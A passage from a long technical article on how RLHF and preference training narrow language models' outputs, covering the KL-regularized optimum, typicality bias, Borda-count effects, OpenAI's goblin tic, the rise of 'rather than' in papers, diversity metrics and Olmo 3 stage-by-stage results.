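They are more concerned with another cause of it, the reference model. At $\beta=1$, the outputs match the raters' split only if the reference model started with equal probabilities. Suppose it gave one response 99% and the other 1%, and 70% of raters preferred the rarer one. The ideal trained model would still give the common response 98% of the time. With a weaker penalty of $\beta=0.1$, it would give that response only about 2% of the time. A strong penalty keeps the outputs close to the reference model's, while a weak one exaggerates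 the raters' majority, so neither reproduces the 70–30 split.

Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and compared their starting probabilities. One response usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward models' preferences were spread much more evenly. They suggest that length may be the cause, since a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so shrinks quickly as the response gets longer.

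However, these are probabilities of exact wordings. A model can phrase the same joke or opinion in thousands of ways, so it can express it often even if each wording is very unlikely. A 99–1 split between two strings therefore doesn't mean a 99–1 split between two ideas, and the measurement probably overstates how close these models were to never expressing a point of view.

Matching the raters' split makes sense for a question of taste, such as whether to suggest coffee or tea, but not for a question with one correct answer. If 70% of raters recognise the correct answer to a sum, the model should give that answer every time. Some of the disagreements among InstructGPT's contractors were probably mistakes. Amplifying the majority removes both errors and minority tastes, and the votes alone aren't enough to tell them apart.

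### Adding a preference for the typical

So far the raters could have preferred anything. *Verbalized Sampling* combines the exact solution with typicality bias by substituting its own formula for the reward, $r_{\text{true}}+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}+\epsilon$. The noise term cancels. Since $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$ is just $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$, the result is

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

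If $\alpha$ is zero, equally good responses keep their original proportions. If it is positive, the exponent is greater than one, which makes common responses more likely and rare ones less likely. *Verbalized Sampling* describes the bias as a tie-breaker, which matters most when many responses are about equally good, as with jokes and stories.

With the paper's lower estimate of $\alpha$, 0.57, and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. The table applies this to four equally good coffee jokes. The last column shows how much the result depends on one assumption about measuring typicality.

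| Joke | Reference model | β = 1 (exponent 1.57) | β = 0.1 (exponent 6.7) | β = 0.1, typicality averaged over 20 tokens (exponent 1.29) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | 40% | 48% | 87% | 44% |
| Second | 30% | 31% | 13% | 30% |
| Third | 20% | 16% | 0.8% | 18% |
| Rarest | 10% | 5% | 0.008% | 7% |

At an exponent of 6.7, the rarest joke drops from one request in ten to about one in 12,500. For it to become as common as the leading joke, 72% of raters would have to prefer it on merit alone.

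These figures are only an illustration, because the derivation uses the log-probability of a whole response, while the researchers estimated $\alpha$ from the average per token. For jokes of 20 tokens each, their estimate corresponds to a bias one-twentieth as strong on the log-probability of the whole response. The exponent then drops to about 1.29, and the four jokes keep nearly their original shares. Longer responses would bring the exponent closer to one, although their total log-probabilities also differ more.

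Rewards affect the solution only through $r/\beta$, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. The estimate of $\alpha$ comes from a regression on helpfulness ratings. Another project's reward model may use a different scale, so a $\beta$ of 0.1 in one recipe may not be comparable with 0.1 in another.

The derivation also uses the same symbol for two models. Typicality was a base model's probability, but the KL penalty is usually measured against the model after SFT. If the two models differ, the solution multiplies the SFT model's probability by the base model's probability raised to the power $\alpha/\beta$. Training would then favour what is common in pretraining text, even where SFT had taught the model something else. If $\alpha$ is positive, the direction of this effect is clear, but its size is uncertain.

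### Two problems with the target

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that much of the loss of variety can occur even when the data are unbiased and training succeeds. They treat $\pi^*$ as a target distribution the developer has chosen, usually without working out its shape. With common settings, nearly all of its probability may lie on one good answer.

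One reason is that small differences in reward become enormous differences in probability. A reward gap of 0.1 corresponds to a vote split of about 52.5% to 47.5%. With a $\beta$ of 0.001, which the researchers describe as commonly used, the preferred answer becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as an alternative that was equally likely before RLHF. Replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability, does not solve this problem because the optimal policy still contains the same exponential.

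The other reason is that equal rewards leave the reference model's proportions unchanged. If two answers receive the same reward but one is 100 times as likely under the reference model, it remains 100 times as likely at the optimum, whatever the value of $\beta$. More exploration would not help, because the rare answer is still rare under the optimal policy.

The phrase "designed to mode collapse" covers both problems, but only the first, in which rewards differ slightly, creates new concentration among good answers. When good answers earn exactly equal rewards, the model stops producing bad answers and keeps the good ones in their old proportions. Ties are normal with checkable rewards, where every correct answer typically scores 1. A reward model trained on preferences gives almost every response a slightly different score, so the first problem is more relevant to RLHF.

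A weak penalty can also help an unusual response. GX-Chen and colleagues show that two answers are equally likely when the rarer one's extra reward equals $\beta$ times the difference in log reference probability. They tested this in a small simulation with a common answer worth 0.75 and a rarer one worth 1. The formula predicted that the rarer answer would overtake at a $\beta$ of about 0.132, and in the simulation it did so between 0.15 and 0.10.

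Under this rule, at $\beta=0.1$ a joke that started out 100 times rarer than the mugging joke would become equally common if 61% of raters preferred it to the mugging joke. The amplification would therefore boost a fresh joke as much as a stale one if raters slightly preferred it, provided that training sampled the fresh joke often enough to learn its reward.

### Votes without strength of feeling

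The argument so far takes the reward as given, but fitting a single score to many people's votes already favours some kinds of response over others, because the score ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose that 100 raters would score two jokes for enjoyment out of ten as follows:

| | 60 raters | 40 raters | Average enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugging joke | 5 | 4 | 4.6 |
| Cold-brew joke | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |

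The mugging joke wins the vote 60–40. If the two jokes start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 0.1, the ideal trained model tells it 98% of the time, which gives an average enjoyment of about 4.6. Telling each joke half the time would give 5.3, and telling each person their own favourite would give 6.6. These averages assume that one person's nine is worth the same as another's, which is debatable, but counting every vote equally also assumes something about how to weigh people's preferences.

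A mild preference can even look like an overwhelming one if every rater shares it. If all 100 raters found the mugging joke very slightly better, a Bradley–Terry model fit to those votes alone would keep increasing the reward gap without limit, because any finite gap implies some chance of a dissenting vote. In practice, other data and limits on training stop this, but a small advantage that everyone notices can still receive a much larger reward than a big advantage that raters disagree about.

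*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) restates a theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses in the same order as a Borda count. In this voting method, which can be used with more than two options, each voter ranks the options, and an option gets one point for every option below it. In the paper's example, two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins because nobody ranks it last, even though three of the five people like blue best.

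According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a Borda count rewards broad acceptability over strong support, so it can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this could help explain why assistants seem like "the safe average", apart from any deliberate safety training. Without a KL penalty, the model always gives the response with the highest Borda score, as *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out.

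But ignoring how strongly people prefer one response to another doesn't always favour the bland option. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs an example in which three queries act as voters ranking three strategies. One strategy comes first on two queries and last on the third, and wins the Borda count with 4 points. Another has the highest total usefulness but gets only 3 points because it comes second every time. Here the more consistent strategy loses, but which kind of response is disadvantaged depends on differences in preference strength that the rankings don't record.

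The choice of responses to compare can also change the winner. Suppose the cold-brew joke has a near-copy that everyone finds slightly worse. The 60 raters rank the mugging joke first and the copy last, while the other 40 rank the cold-brew joke first and the mugging joke last. The cold-brew joke gets 140 points to the mugging joke's 120, so it wins even though no one has changed their mind about the original two. In RLHF, the responses that raters compare usually come from the model itself. If the model tells one joke in many slightly different ways, the best version could gain a similar advantage.

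The link to the Borda count holds exactly only under ideal conditions. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* assumes that the developer knows the population's preference on every pair and can score each response independently. Real reward models are trained on a small sample of pairs and must generalise from it. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF respects pairwise majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison, as happened with most of the InstructGPT data. Under majority rule, blue would beat red in the colour example, but the mugging joke would still beat the cold-brew joke because majority rule, like the Borda count, doesn't account for how strongly people feel.

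### How close does training come to the optimum?

The KL penalty rules out complete collapse in theory. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the exact optimum does too, because the exponential of a finite reward in the formula is never zero. This is a weak guarantee for users, however. The rarest joke in the earlier example still had a one in 12,500 chance of appearing on each request, so hardly anyone would see it.

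Developers also tend to stop training before it reaches the optimum. Xiao and colleagues note that early stopping reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, because the model is still moving towards the same optimum. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes an early alternative to a fixed $\beta$, in which developers picked a target divergence from the reference model and a controller raised $\beta$ when the divergence was too high and lowered it when the divergence was too low. The target limits the average change, but it may not protect variety on every prompt. On the coffee prompt, complete collapse onto the mugging joke requires a divergence of only 1.6 nats.

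In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, changing $\beta$ had much less effect than the exact solution might suggest. Reducing it from 1 to 0.1 should raise the raters' odds to the tenth power. In their ordinary RLHF runs, the entropy of Llama-2-7B's outputs fell only from 1.05 to 0.92, and that of OPT-1.3B's barely changed (1.84 and 1.85). Both models stayed very close to their reference models, so these runs were probably far from the optimum.

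Training can also concentrate outputs more than the optimum requires. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed how probabilities change during training when the objective is average reward with no KL penalty. In their idealised model, the push on each answer equals its current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the model's current average. Suppose two good jokes score 1 and have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, while all other answers score 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both jokes have an advantage of 0.2. The pushes are 0.10 and 0.06, so the more common joke's lead grows even though both jokes have the same reward.

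Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable, but the advantage shrinks as the model stops producing bad answers. In this example, the drift between the good jokes slows too, and a training run may end long before one of them disappears. The researchers' test used a two-dimensional grid with several equally rewarded regions, not a language model. A standard algorithm put most of its probability on one region, even with an added entropy bonus.

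GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, equally for answering "1" or "2" in the correct format. Across a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one run ended with the model giving a single answer, usually "1", which was more likely at the start. The exact optimum would have preserved the original ratio of ones to twos. Unless that ratio was already extreme, the training process must have caused some of the collapse.

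*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) attributes lost diversity to the way a model approaches its target. Reinforcement learning implicitly minimises the reverse KL divergence, which heavily penalises a model for producing outputs the target makes very unlikely, but penalises it less for missing part of the target. A model that can't match the whole target may therefore settle on one region of it. GX-Chen and colleagues respond to this general view by arguing that a sufficiently flexible model can match the whole target, so the target's shape matters more. Both explanations can hold if training in practice falls short of a target that is already narrow.

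The same researchers found much less dramatic results on a more realistic task. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts with a learned reward model and tested it on creative questions. Training with two standard algorithms reduced a measure of diversity in meaning from 0.22 to about 0.19. The average number of distinct kinds of answer fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one algorithm and 3.88 with the other, both well within the margin of error. Diversity of wording rose from 0.41 to about 0.50.

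## How do rewarded habits of style spread through deployed models?

Small training runs leave out much of what happens in deployment, where companies train new models partly on older models' outputs and huge numbers of people read the results. Two cases from 2026 show more of this process. In one, OpenAI traced the frequent mentions of goblins in its models' outputs. In the other, researchers studied a sharp rise in the use of the phrase "rather than" in academic papers.

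### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its responses for verbal tics. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't give the original rates and did not find the increase alarming at the time.

Creature metaphors became more common again with GPT-5.4. OpenAI found them concentrated in responses to users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy", which instructed the model to be playful and enjoy the world's strangeness. This personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Such mentions were therefore about 78 times as common per response with the personality as without it.

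The instruction could explain part of this difference by itself. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI compared outputs the model wrote for the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured outputs with these words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI doesn't report how large the advantage was, but even a slight one can have a large effect if training amplifies it.

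OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present. Yet as creature words became more common under that instruction, their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without it. The exact solution in the previous section would not predict this spread because it treats each prompt separately. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a habit learned under one instruction can appear under others.

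The habit could also pass from one model to the next. Developers reuse some of a model's outputs as example answers for SFT, and if those outputs contain a tic, the next round of training reinforces it. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures, and it filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. That model never offered the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

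OpenAI did not report retraining a model without the reward, which would have been the most direct test of its explanation. The comparison of outputs and the spread during training are still strong evidence that the reward contributed. They provide little evidence about human taste, because OpenAI describes a reward for one personality and does not say that human raters caused the problem. The creature metaphors also don't show familiar writing beating unusual writing. OpenAI says that a single "little goblin" could be charming, and the trouble came from how many there were.

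### "Rather than" in research papers

The other case is "rather than", a phrase few readers would notice in a single use. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) counted it in 4,744 papers on natural language processing (NLP) from 2019 and 1,821 from 2026. Its rate rose about sevenfold, from 0.134 to 0.993 per 1,000 words, and the average 2026 paper used it eight times. "Instead of" became less common over the same period, so authors were not simply using every kind of contrast more.

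The researchers then gave several AI models the titles and abstracts of real papers and asked them to write the rest. None of the prompts contained the phrase. The table shows how often it appeared per 1,000 words in the first drafts.

| Writer | Papers based on 2019 abstracts | Papers based on 2026 abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.07–0.11 | 1.06–1.11 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 1.62 | 1.80 |
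| GPT-6-sol | 1.98 | 2.24 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 1.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.72 | 1.06 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Tülu 3 8B, final | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The GPT figures come from 200 papers per column, and the Claude and Tülu figures from 45 or 46. The original authors' rates differ slightly between the two samples.

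The newer commercial models used the phrase far more often than the 2019 authors did. The 2026 authors used it about as often as the Claude models, as one would expect if many of them had help from such models, though the study can't show how much of any paper an AI wrote. In 793 papers with more than one public version, the rate rose slightly with revision, from 0.92 to 0.99. If future models learn from these papers, the phrase would also spread through text that people have published under their own names.

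To see whether preference training could be the source, Zamaraeva and colleagues examined four public sets of preference pairs. They estimated how much including "rather than" changed a response's odds of being chosen, holding length fixed. The odds ratios were 1.37 in HelpSteer2 and 1.24 in HelpSteer3, where people made the choices. At those ratios, a response with the phrase would be chosen over an otherwise evenly matched one without it about 58% and 55% of the time, respectively. In the other two datasets, which used AI judges, the ratios were only 1.09 and 0.99.

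These are associations, and responses that contain "rather than" may be better in other ways. The ratios also don't predict which phrases became common. HelpSteer3's raters favoured "instead of" at least as much as "rather than", with a ratio of 1.31, but "instead of" became less common in the papers.

A test with matched sentences removes some of these differences. The researchers took 424 sentences from real papers and deleted the "rather than" clause from each. Four open reward models scored the original higher than the shortened version in 76% to 89% of cases. Replacing the deleted clause with one of the same length but no contrast produced over half of the gain in score on average, so much of the preference was for more text. The original still scored higher than this replacement in 67% to 71% of cases.

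The replacement clauses also differed in content, so the models may have been rewarding what the original clause said. All four models belong to one family, Skywork. For three of them, the clause gained more in sentences that one of the study's human readers found annoying than in sentences the same reader found legitimate. This difference did not appear with a second reader's labels.

### The cost of repetition

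The readers were two of the study's authors, who labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase without being told which papers they came from. One found 11.5% of the uses from 2026 annoying, compared with 1.6% of those from 2019. The other found 8.3% annoying from 2026 and none from 2019. They seldom agreed on which uses were annoying. Of the 652 from 2026, 116 annoyed at least one reader and only 13 annoyed both.

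A small chance of annoyance accumulates over a paper. If each use has a probability $p$ of annoying a reader, and the uses are independent, then the probability that at least one of $k$ uses does so is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

When $p$ is 11.5%, a paper with eight uses has a 62% chance of containing at least one annoying use. The researchers estimated that 51% of the actual papers, many of which have fewer uses, contained a use that would annoy the first reader, and 42% contained one that would annoy the second.

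Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that preference training fails to detect this problem. Developers want models to seem honest and careful, and a model can easily seem careful by mentioning a stronger claim and declining to make it, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". In a single response, this may look like good judgement and win a rater's vote, but the vote doesn't measure how the phrase affects someone who reads it eight times in one paper and again in the next.

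A reward $r(x,y)$ depends on one prompt and one response, so it cannot represent a harm that depends on what the reader has seen elsewhere. If a model already uses a phrase in nearly every response, both responses in a pair will usually contain it, so raters' choices between them will provide little evidence of whether they are tired of it. Comparing two complete papers could capture repetition within each paper, but not across everything a person reads.

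Some experimental evidence supports the link with honesty. In UltraFeedback, one of the AI-judged datasets, the developers randomly assigned instructions to the models that wrote the responses. Compared with an instruction to be helpful, an instruction to be honest raised the odds of "rather than" by 15% and the odds of "not X but Y" by 34%. The models dated from 2023 and were only following an instruction, so this doesn't show that training for honesty has the same effect.

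AI judges may reward the form of a contrast even when the contrast has no purpose. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, studied the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y". They asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to compare answers that contained the construction with versions that kept only Y. On a scale where 0.5 is a tie, its average preference for the construction was 0.632 when the context called for it and 0.630 when nothing in the context had suggested X.

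### Does preference training add the habit?

The Tülu 3 results in the table count against the conjecture. The three checkpoints come from the same training process, and the rate of "rather than" was no higher in the final model than after SFT. The rate fell by half in papers based on 2026 abstracts. GPT-4o also used the phrase rarely, although OpenAI had trained it on preferences. Preference training alone is therefore not enough to produce the habit.

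The Tülu test is weak, however. Its papers were about a quarter of the requested length, and each checkpoint's first drafts contained only 21 to 26 uses of the phrase in total. The preference data came from an AI judge with an odds ratio of only 1.09, so we can't infer from the result what training on the human choices in HelpSteer would do. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect the cause is commercial developers' preference data and objectives, which outsiders can't inspect.

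The Mandarin construction became more common after preference training. Peng and colleagues gave 1,061 Chinese prompts to successive checkpoints of two open models, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. Between SFT and DPO, the construction's rate rose by 0.15 uses per 10,000 characters in Tülu 3 and 0.12 in OLMo 2. These increases are far too small to explain the habit in five commercial models, which used the construction between 1.1 and 3.1 times per 10,000 characters.

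It is also unclear whether the preference data caused the increases. Among about 272,000 pairs in the Tülu data, the construction appeared in 86 chosen answers and 75 rejected ones. Adjusted for length and the proportion of Chinese text, the odds ratios were 0.95 for Tülu and 1.04 for OLMo, with wide margins of error that included 1. Peng and colleagues therefore describe the link between training stages and the construction as observational.

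*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) calls RLHF "probably the decisive" source of the "not X but Y" pattern in models' English. It acknowledges that this is an inference from research on single words, and its measurements don't compare models before and after preference training. It also attributes the pattern to pretraining text, since advertising copy and motivational posts are full of emphatic contrasts.

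### "Delve" and other overused words

The rate of "delves" in biomedical abstracts on PubMed rose from 0.2 per million words in 2020 to 14.4 in 2024. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words that had surged in this way and that ChatGPT-3.5 overused. These words were much rarer in Wikipedia, news text and older abstracts than in abstracts written by ChatGPT, so the model was probably not just copying its pretraining data.

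They then asked people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words. The 607 ratings they kept showed no significant preference overall. But when "delve" appeared in the first sentence, participants chose the other abstract about 58% of the time. Juzek and Ward suspect some participants had become wary of a word already notorious as a sign of AI writing. The researchers had also forced ChatGPT to use the words, which may have made those abstracts worse.

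In a follow-up with an improved design, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) first had the base and assistant versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue nearly 10,000 abstracts. "Underscore" was about 29 times as frequent in the assistant's text. "Nuanced" was 84 times as frequent, but that figure is unreliable because the base model used the word only about once in 2.3 million words. The assistant version had gone through both SFT and preference training, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

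For the rating experiment, the researchers had the assistant model write many versions of each abstract and selected 30 pairs of similar length. One version in each pair contained many of the words the assistant favoured, and the other few. The researchers excluded "delve" and other notorious words. Participants came from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, to resemble the workforce that often rates responses for AI companies. In 4,039 ratings, they chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

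A simple test found this preference statistically significant. A second analysis allowed for differences between participants and between abstracts, but it tested the 52.4% against zero. The same figures put it only about 1.5 standard errors from an even split, which is weak evidence of any preference. Even if real, a preference this small would multiply the odds by only about 2.6 in the exact solution with a $\beta$ of 0.1, far short of the 29-fold increase in "underscore". A weaker KL penalty or another training stage would have to account for the rest.

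Pairs with "nuanced" showed the opposite preference, with only 46.6% of choices favouring the version with more overused words. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after seeing the data, so it needs a new test. Together with the result for "delve", it suggests that the argument about repetition needs qualifying, because raters who have seen a word too often can vote against it. Preference data can therefore eventually reflect the drawback of repetition, but by then the habit may have spread through several generations of models.

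### Are readers just tired of it?

A rival explanation is that the phrases themselves are fine, but readers see them too often. Every writer has mannerisms, but few people read the same writer all day. One person may see an assistant's frequent phrase in emails, reports and answers to questions, and tire of it even if it is an ordinary expression that training never particularly rewarded.

Some psychological research supports this. The mere-exposure effect makes people like familiar things more, but Zamaraeva and colleagues cite research in which the effect weakens and then reverses after many exposures. A phrase could therefore win votes while it is mildly familiar and lose them after people have seen it many times. People who have noticed a phrase can also come to overestimate how often it appears.

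Exposure alone does not easily explain the two readers' labels, because they judged old and new papers in the same sessions, with the same accumulated irritation, and objected almost only to the new ones. Subject matter may explain part of the difference, since a sentence about recent AI models reveals its date. But the new uses also differed in content. None of the 2019 uses in two later samples declined a stronger claim in the way described above, while many uses in AI-written papers did. In one of those samples, the first reader disliked 52% of the uses that declined a stronger claim and 9% of the others, and the second disliked 21% and 5%.

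The Mandarin study is consistent with this. Peng and colleagues classed 52.8% of the models' uses as correct but unnecessary, compared with 33.3% of human writers' uses. The human figure is based on only 33 examples, and AI models made the initial classifications for both groups.

The evidence that annoyance grows with exposure is mixed. The first reader in the English study felt increasingly irritated, but their rate of "annoying" labels did not rise steadily over the 1,000 examples. The second reader's rate for 2026 papers rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day.

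User complaints can't show whether a pattern annoys readers because they see it so often or because it is bad writing. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* that such reports don't isolate what happened in training. They propose measuring how often a pattern appears and, separately, how often it appears without a good reason in its context. If annoyance rises with the first measure while the second stays constant, exposure is the better explanation. If annoyance follows the unnecessary uses, even among readers who have seen few of them, the problem is the writing itself.

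An experiment could show readers either many or few ordinary human uses of a phrase, then have both groups judge the same new examples. Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest a version of this. If exposure causes the annoyance, readers who saw many uses should be more annoyed, including by examples from 2019. If the models' uses are worse, both groups should object mainly to those.

Testing whether preference training causes the habit requires a different experiment. Peng and colleagues propose starting from the same SFT model, editing only the preference pairs that contain the construction, and repeating the training with several random seeds. If the model trained on the edited data used the construction less, the preference data would be at least partly responsible. Readers could still be tired of the construction, but that would explain why they mind it, not why models write it.

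## Does preference training narrow the range of outputs?

The third claim in the criticism is that outputs become less diverse in meaning as well as in wording. A model can overuse a phrase and still produce responses that express different ideas. Testing the claim requires a way to score how much a model's responses to the same prompt differ.

### Ways of measuring variety

Suppose a model answers the request for a coffee joke 16 times. The simplest measure of diversity counts the different words, pairs of words and longer runs of words that occur anywhere in the 16 responses. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses a version that covers runs of one to five tokens and adjusts for length, since longer responses contain more distinct runs by chance. This measure misses repeated ideas, so a model that told the mugging joke in 16 different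 wordings would score well.

Embedding distance comes closer to measuring meaning. An embedding model converts each response into a vector, a long list of numbers, and gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For $K$ responses with vectors $e_1,\dots,e_K$, the measure is one minus the average cosine over all pairs:

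$$D = 1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

Answers to the same prompt usually share a subject, vocabulary and format, so their embedding vectors lie close together even when their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in pairs of responses that answered one prompt with different ideas, which it identified using clustering and a language model's labels. The median cosine similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, compared with about 0.11 for responses to unrelated prompts.

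The Vendi Score turns the same cosines into an effective number of different responses. The cosines go into a $K \times K$ matrix, which is then divided by $K$. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ add up to one, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The score is 1 when every response has the same vector and $K$ when all the vectors are at right angles to each other. The table gives both measures for 16 coffee jokes, assuming that repeats of a joke are identical and that any two different jokes have a cosine similarity of 0.7.

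| The 16 responses | Embedding distance | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| One joke 16 times | 0 | 1 |
| One joke 15 times, another once | 0.04 | 1.1 |
| Two jokes, eight times each | 0.16 | 1.5 |
| 16 different jokes | 0.30 | 3.9 |

Sixteen different jokes can get a Vendi Score below four, so the score is better for comparing models than for counting their ideas. It also uses the same embeddings as the distance measure, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

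Another measure uses a classifier that estimates whether one text implies or contradicts another. The score is 0 when all the responses imply one another, 1 when they neither imply nor contradict one another, and above 1 when contradictions outweigh agreement. This measure can separate opinions that embeddings place close together, such as praise and criticism of remote work. But the classifier was trained on single sentences, so Karouzos and colleagues have to compare the first sentence of one response with the first of another, the second with the second, and so on. A high score may mean that a model expresses several opinions, or only that its responses are incoherent.

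Some researchers measure a model's uncertainty about the next token instead. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes this from the variety of finished outputs and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. For example, a model could have many likely choices for each word in a story and still end every story with a wedding. None of these measures accounts for quality.

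### A mistaken diagnosis in 2022

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous writer Janus, did much to link RLHF with a loss of variety. It compared GPT-3's base model with text-davinci-002, a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 almost always replied that there was no one answer, and it often assigned a probability above 99% to a single next token. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, the base model spread its choices fairly evenly, slightly favouring 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Text-davinci-002 favoured some numbers over others even when the prompt asked for the roll of a fair die.

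Janus also tried raising the temperature. The answers barely changed at 1.4, and at 1.9 they became incoherent without regaining any useful variety. Training had apparently done more than make already likely answers more likely.

Janus originally blamed RLHF in the post's title, but added a correction after several sources said that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. Before the correction, Janus had been discussing the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people for months, and nobody had objected. The model's successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with RLHF and did not have the same bias toward 97.

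Human ratings may still have contributed, because they helped determine which samples the model imitated. But reinforcement learning against a reward model can't explain what this model did, so the amplification described earlier can't either.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, a 2023 paper by Robert Kirk and colleagues, found that outputs were less diverse after RLHF than after SFT. According to Karouzos and colleagues' summary, RLHF made responses more alike both for the same prompt and across different prompts. Because the comparison starts from the SFT model, this result alone can't show how much variety SFT had already removed.

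Later studies disagreed about which training stage reduced the diversity of outputs. Karouzos and colleagues list one that attributed the loss in storytelling to DPO, one that attributed the loss in creative tasks to the reward stage, and one that attributed the loss in reasoning to SFT. Each could be right about the models it tested. Training recipes differ in their data as well as their methods, and these studies had not separated the effects of the two.

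### Stage-by-stage losses in Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues followed 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model family with 7 billion parameters in the size they tested. All 13 share one base model. The developers published checkpoints from three lines of training:

- **Think** models reason at length before answering. SFT used about 2.3 million worked answers from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards followed.
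- **Instruct** models answer directly. They went through the same three kinds of training, but their SFT examples came from more sources, including several GPT models.
- **RL-Zero** models skipped SFT and DPO. The developers applied reinforcement learning straight to the base model, in six variants with different rewards.

The researchers gave each model prompts from 15 tasks, including summarisation, code, mathematics, story writing and questions about contested topics. Most tasks had about 500 prompts, and every model answered each prompt 16 times. The researchers removed the Think models' reasoning before scoring, so the results cover only final answers.

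The table shows, in percentage points, how much of the base model's embedding distance disappeared at each stage. The last stage of reinforcement learning accounts for the remaining differences in the Think and Instruct lines, apart from rounding.

| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: left at the end | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: left at the end | RL-Zero: left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
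| Average of 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | 38% | −38 | −23 | 34% | 93% |
| Story writing | −56 | −6 | 37% | −49 | −9 | 37% | 100% |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | −75 | −3 | 22% | −65 | −11 | 22% | 95% |
| News summaries (XSum) | −80 | −6 | 20% | −37 | −44 | 18% | 94% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −66 | −13 | 21% | −8 | −48 | 33% | 99% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −64 | −6 | 30% | −39 | +21 | 45% | 95% |

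The finished Think and Instruct models each kept only about a third of the base model's variety, but they lost it at different stages. DPO removed far more in the Instruct line than in the Think line, where SFT had left less to remove. DPO removed over a third of the variety that remained after SFT in the Instruct line, and about a tenth in the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that once a model's answers are nearly uniform, the chosen and rejected responses in a preference pair both resemble what it already writes, so DPO has little contrast to learn from.

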